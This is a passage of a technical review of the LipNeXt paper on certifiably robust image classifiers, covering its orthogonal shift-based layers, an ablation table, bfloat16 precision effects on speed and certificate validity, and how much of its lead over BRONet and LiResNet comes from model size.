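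This argument requires an image at least $2k-1$ pixels wide for a $k\times k$ kernel. The published theorem omits this condition, and its proof has a gap. For example, the kernel (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) preserves all distances on a row of three pixels. The theorem holds for a 3×3 kernel on a 16×16 feature map.

Together, $R^\top$, the shift and $R$ form an orthogonal convolution with a cross-shaped kernel of five positions, although the paper calls the network convolution-free. Each position holds a projection, much as in the small kernels that BCOP builds its layers from. LipNeXt does not need to assemble this kernel, because it only multiplies matrices and moves pixels.

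The activation takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. If it did this to half of the channels instead, it would equal MaxMin up to a rotation before and after. Adding a learned constant at each position gives the network information about where a pixel is without changing any distances. The table gives certified accuracy (%) at 36/255 for a network with 256 million parameters when one of these choices is changed.

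| Change | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.2 | 44.1 |
| No shifts | 53.6 | 32.0 |
| Shift every channel | 67.4 | 39.1 |
| Zeros at the edges instead of wrap-around | 72.6 | 43.7 |
| No position values | 72.1 | 43.2 |
| MaxMin activation | 72.7 | 43.5 |
| No correction at the end of each epoch | 72.3 | 43.3 |
| No Lookahead | 72.4 | 43.5 |

Only the shifts make a large difference. Without them, the network processes every position separately until the final pooling, yet it still certifies more than half of the CIFAR-10 test images. The other changes lower the score by about a point or less, and the results have no error bars. The score without the correction may be too high, since the matrices' norms could drift above 1 and invalidate some certificates.

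### Why numerical precision affects speed

LipNeXt trains in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that GPUs process much faster than 32-bit numbers. The format covers about the same range as the 32-bit one but keeps only two to three significant digits, so the next number it can represent after 1 is 1.0078.

Power iteration makes bfloat16 risky for LiResNet. The loss contains the product of the estimated block norms, and rounding twelve norms to bfloat16 can change their product by almost 5%. *LipNeXt* does not identify the cause of the overflows that forced LiResNet back to 32-bit numbers. Rounding errors that destabilize training seem the more likely cause, since the range of bfloat16 is probably sufficient.

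BRONet's Fourier transform produces complex numbers, each of which the usual training software stores as two 32-bit numbers. A complex value therefore takes four times as much memory as a bfloat16 value, and BRONet cannot make full use of the GPU's fast low-precision hardware. Cayley and LOT also use complex numbers, so they should have the same problem.

LipNeXt needs neither norm estimates nor complex numbers, and its orthogonal matrices keep values from growing or shrinking as they pass through the network. These properties make it much faster. A LipNeXt block has two $c\times c$ matrices and uses each weight once per pixel, as a convolution does. If both networks use a 16×16 feature map, the 1-billion-parameter LipNeXt does almost 30 times as much arithmetic per image as the original LiResNet backbone, but an epoch takes only 1.7 times as long.

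The published times are a poor guide to total training time, because *LipNeXt* does not state how many epochs its ImageNet networks trained for. At 400 epochs, the number used for the original LiResNet, training would take about 59 hours for the 1-billion-parameter LipNeXt and 70 for BRONet. The 2-billion-parameter network trained on two machines, and its developers converted the measured time to a single-machine equivalent.

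Low precision could also make the certificates invalid. Brau and colleagues point out that their validity now depends on the arithmetic of the whole training process. Rounding to bfloat16 changes a number by up to 0.4%. If each of the 32 blocks stretched distances by that much, the network's Lipschitz constant would be 1.13, and the certified radii would be 13% too large. This is a pessimistic case, since rounding errors partly cancel and the correction after each epoch removes accumulated drift. Measuring the norms of the finished matrices in higher precision would show whether the radii are too large, but *LipNeXt* reports no such check.

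### How much of LipNeXt's lead comes from its size

The 1-billion-parameter LipNeXt beats BRONet by 2.7 points of certified accuracy on ImageNet at 36/255, but it has about twelve times as many parameters. The smaller datasets allow a comparison at similar size. The table gives certified accuracy (%) at 36/255 for models trained without generated images.

| Dataset | BRONet | LipNeXt, 64M | LipNeXt, 256M |
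|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 70.6 (68M) | 71.2 | 73.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 40.2 (68M) | 41.3 | 44.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 29.0 (75M) | 32.0 | 35.0 |

At similar size, LipNeXt leads BRONet in certified accuracy by 0.6 points on CIFAR-10, 1.1 on CIFAR-100 and 3.0 on Tiny ImageNet. Quadrupling LipNeXt's size adds 2.0 to 3.0 points more. Its advantage is clearer at larger radii. On CIFAR-10 at 108/255, the 64-million-parameter network leads BRONet by 3.4 points, with almost the same clean accuracy. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of network design, since LipNeXt uses the EMMA loss and BRONet adds logit annealing.

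The best evidence on model size for ImageNet comes from LipNeXt's developers, who varied width and depth on a random selection of 400 classes. They tested at radius 1, about seven times as large as 36/255. Each row below doubles the number of parameters, either by widening a 32-block network or by adding blocks to a 2,048-channel network.

| Parameters | Wider: channels | Certified at 1 | Deeper: blocks | Certified at 1 |
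|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64M | 1,024 | 22.9 | 8 | 22.4 |
| 128M | 1,456 | 24.5 | 16 | 24.7 |
| 256M | 2,048 | 26.2 | 32 | 26.2 |
| 512M | 2,896 | 28.2 | 64 | 26.9 |
| 1B | 4,096 | 30.0 | 128 | 26.8 |

Each doubling of the network's size through width adds 1.6 to 2.0 points, with no sign of levelling off. Depth helps about as much up to 32 blocks and then stops helping. However, the paper reports two scores for the deepest network, which has 128 blocks and 2,048 channels. It scores 26.8% in this comparison and 28.9% in a separate test of different shapes with 1 billion parameters. Either one of the numbers is wrong or two runs can differ by two points. If the higher score is right, depth keeps helping well beyond 32 blocks. In the separate test, 32 blocks scored highest at 30.0% and the other shapes scored between 28.6% and 29.6%, so shape matters much less than size.

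Certified accuracy falls sharply as the number of classes grows. The 1-billion-parameter LipNeXt certifies 30.0% of images at radius 1 with 400 classes, but 21.1% with all 1,000. Hu and colleagues saw a similar effect with LiResNet. Going from 100 to 1,000 ImageNet classes lowered an ordinary network's accuracy by about 10%, but lowered both the clean and the certified accuracy of the robust network by about 30%.

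On the full dataset at radius 1, for which LipNeXt's developers trained separate networks, LiResNet reaches 14.2% certified accuracy, and LipNeXt reaches 21.1% with 1 billion parameters and 22.4% with 2 billion. On 400 classes, the 64-million-parameter LipNeXt scored 76% as high as the 1-billion-parameter one. If that ratio also holds for all 1,000 classes, the smaller network would reach about 16%, and size would account for about 5 of the 6.9 points between the 1-billion-parameter LipNeXt and LiResNet. The rest may partly reflect a poorly tuned baseline, because LiResNet's clean accuracy in this comparison is only 18.8%, against 40.2% for LipNeXt.

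The only evidence of how size affects certified accuracy at 36/255 on the full dataset is that LipNeXt gains 0.9 points when it grows from 1 to 2 billion parameters. If every halving lowers accuracy by the same amount, a LipNeXt of BRONet's size would score about 37%, slightly below BRONet's 37.6%. This extrapolation spans more than three halvings and could easily be off by a point or two, but it gives no reason to think that LipNeXt's layers would beat BRO on ImageNet at equal size. The advantage of LipNeXt's layers is that they make a billion parameters practical. LiResNet gained much less from extra width on CIFAR than LipNeXt did, but nobody appears to have trained LiResNet or BRONet with a billion parameters on ImageNet.
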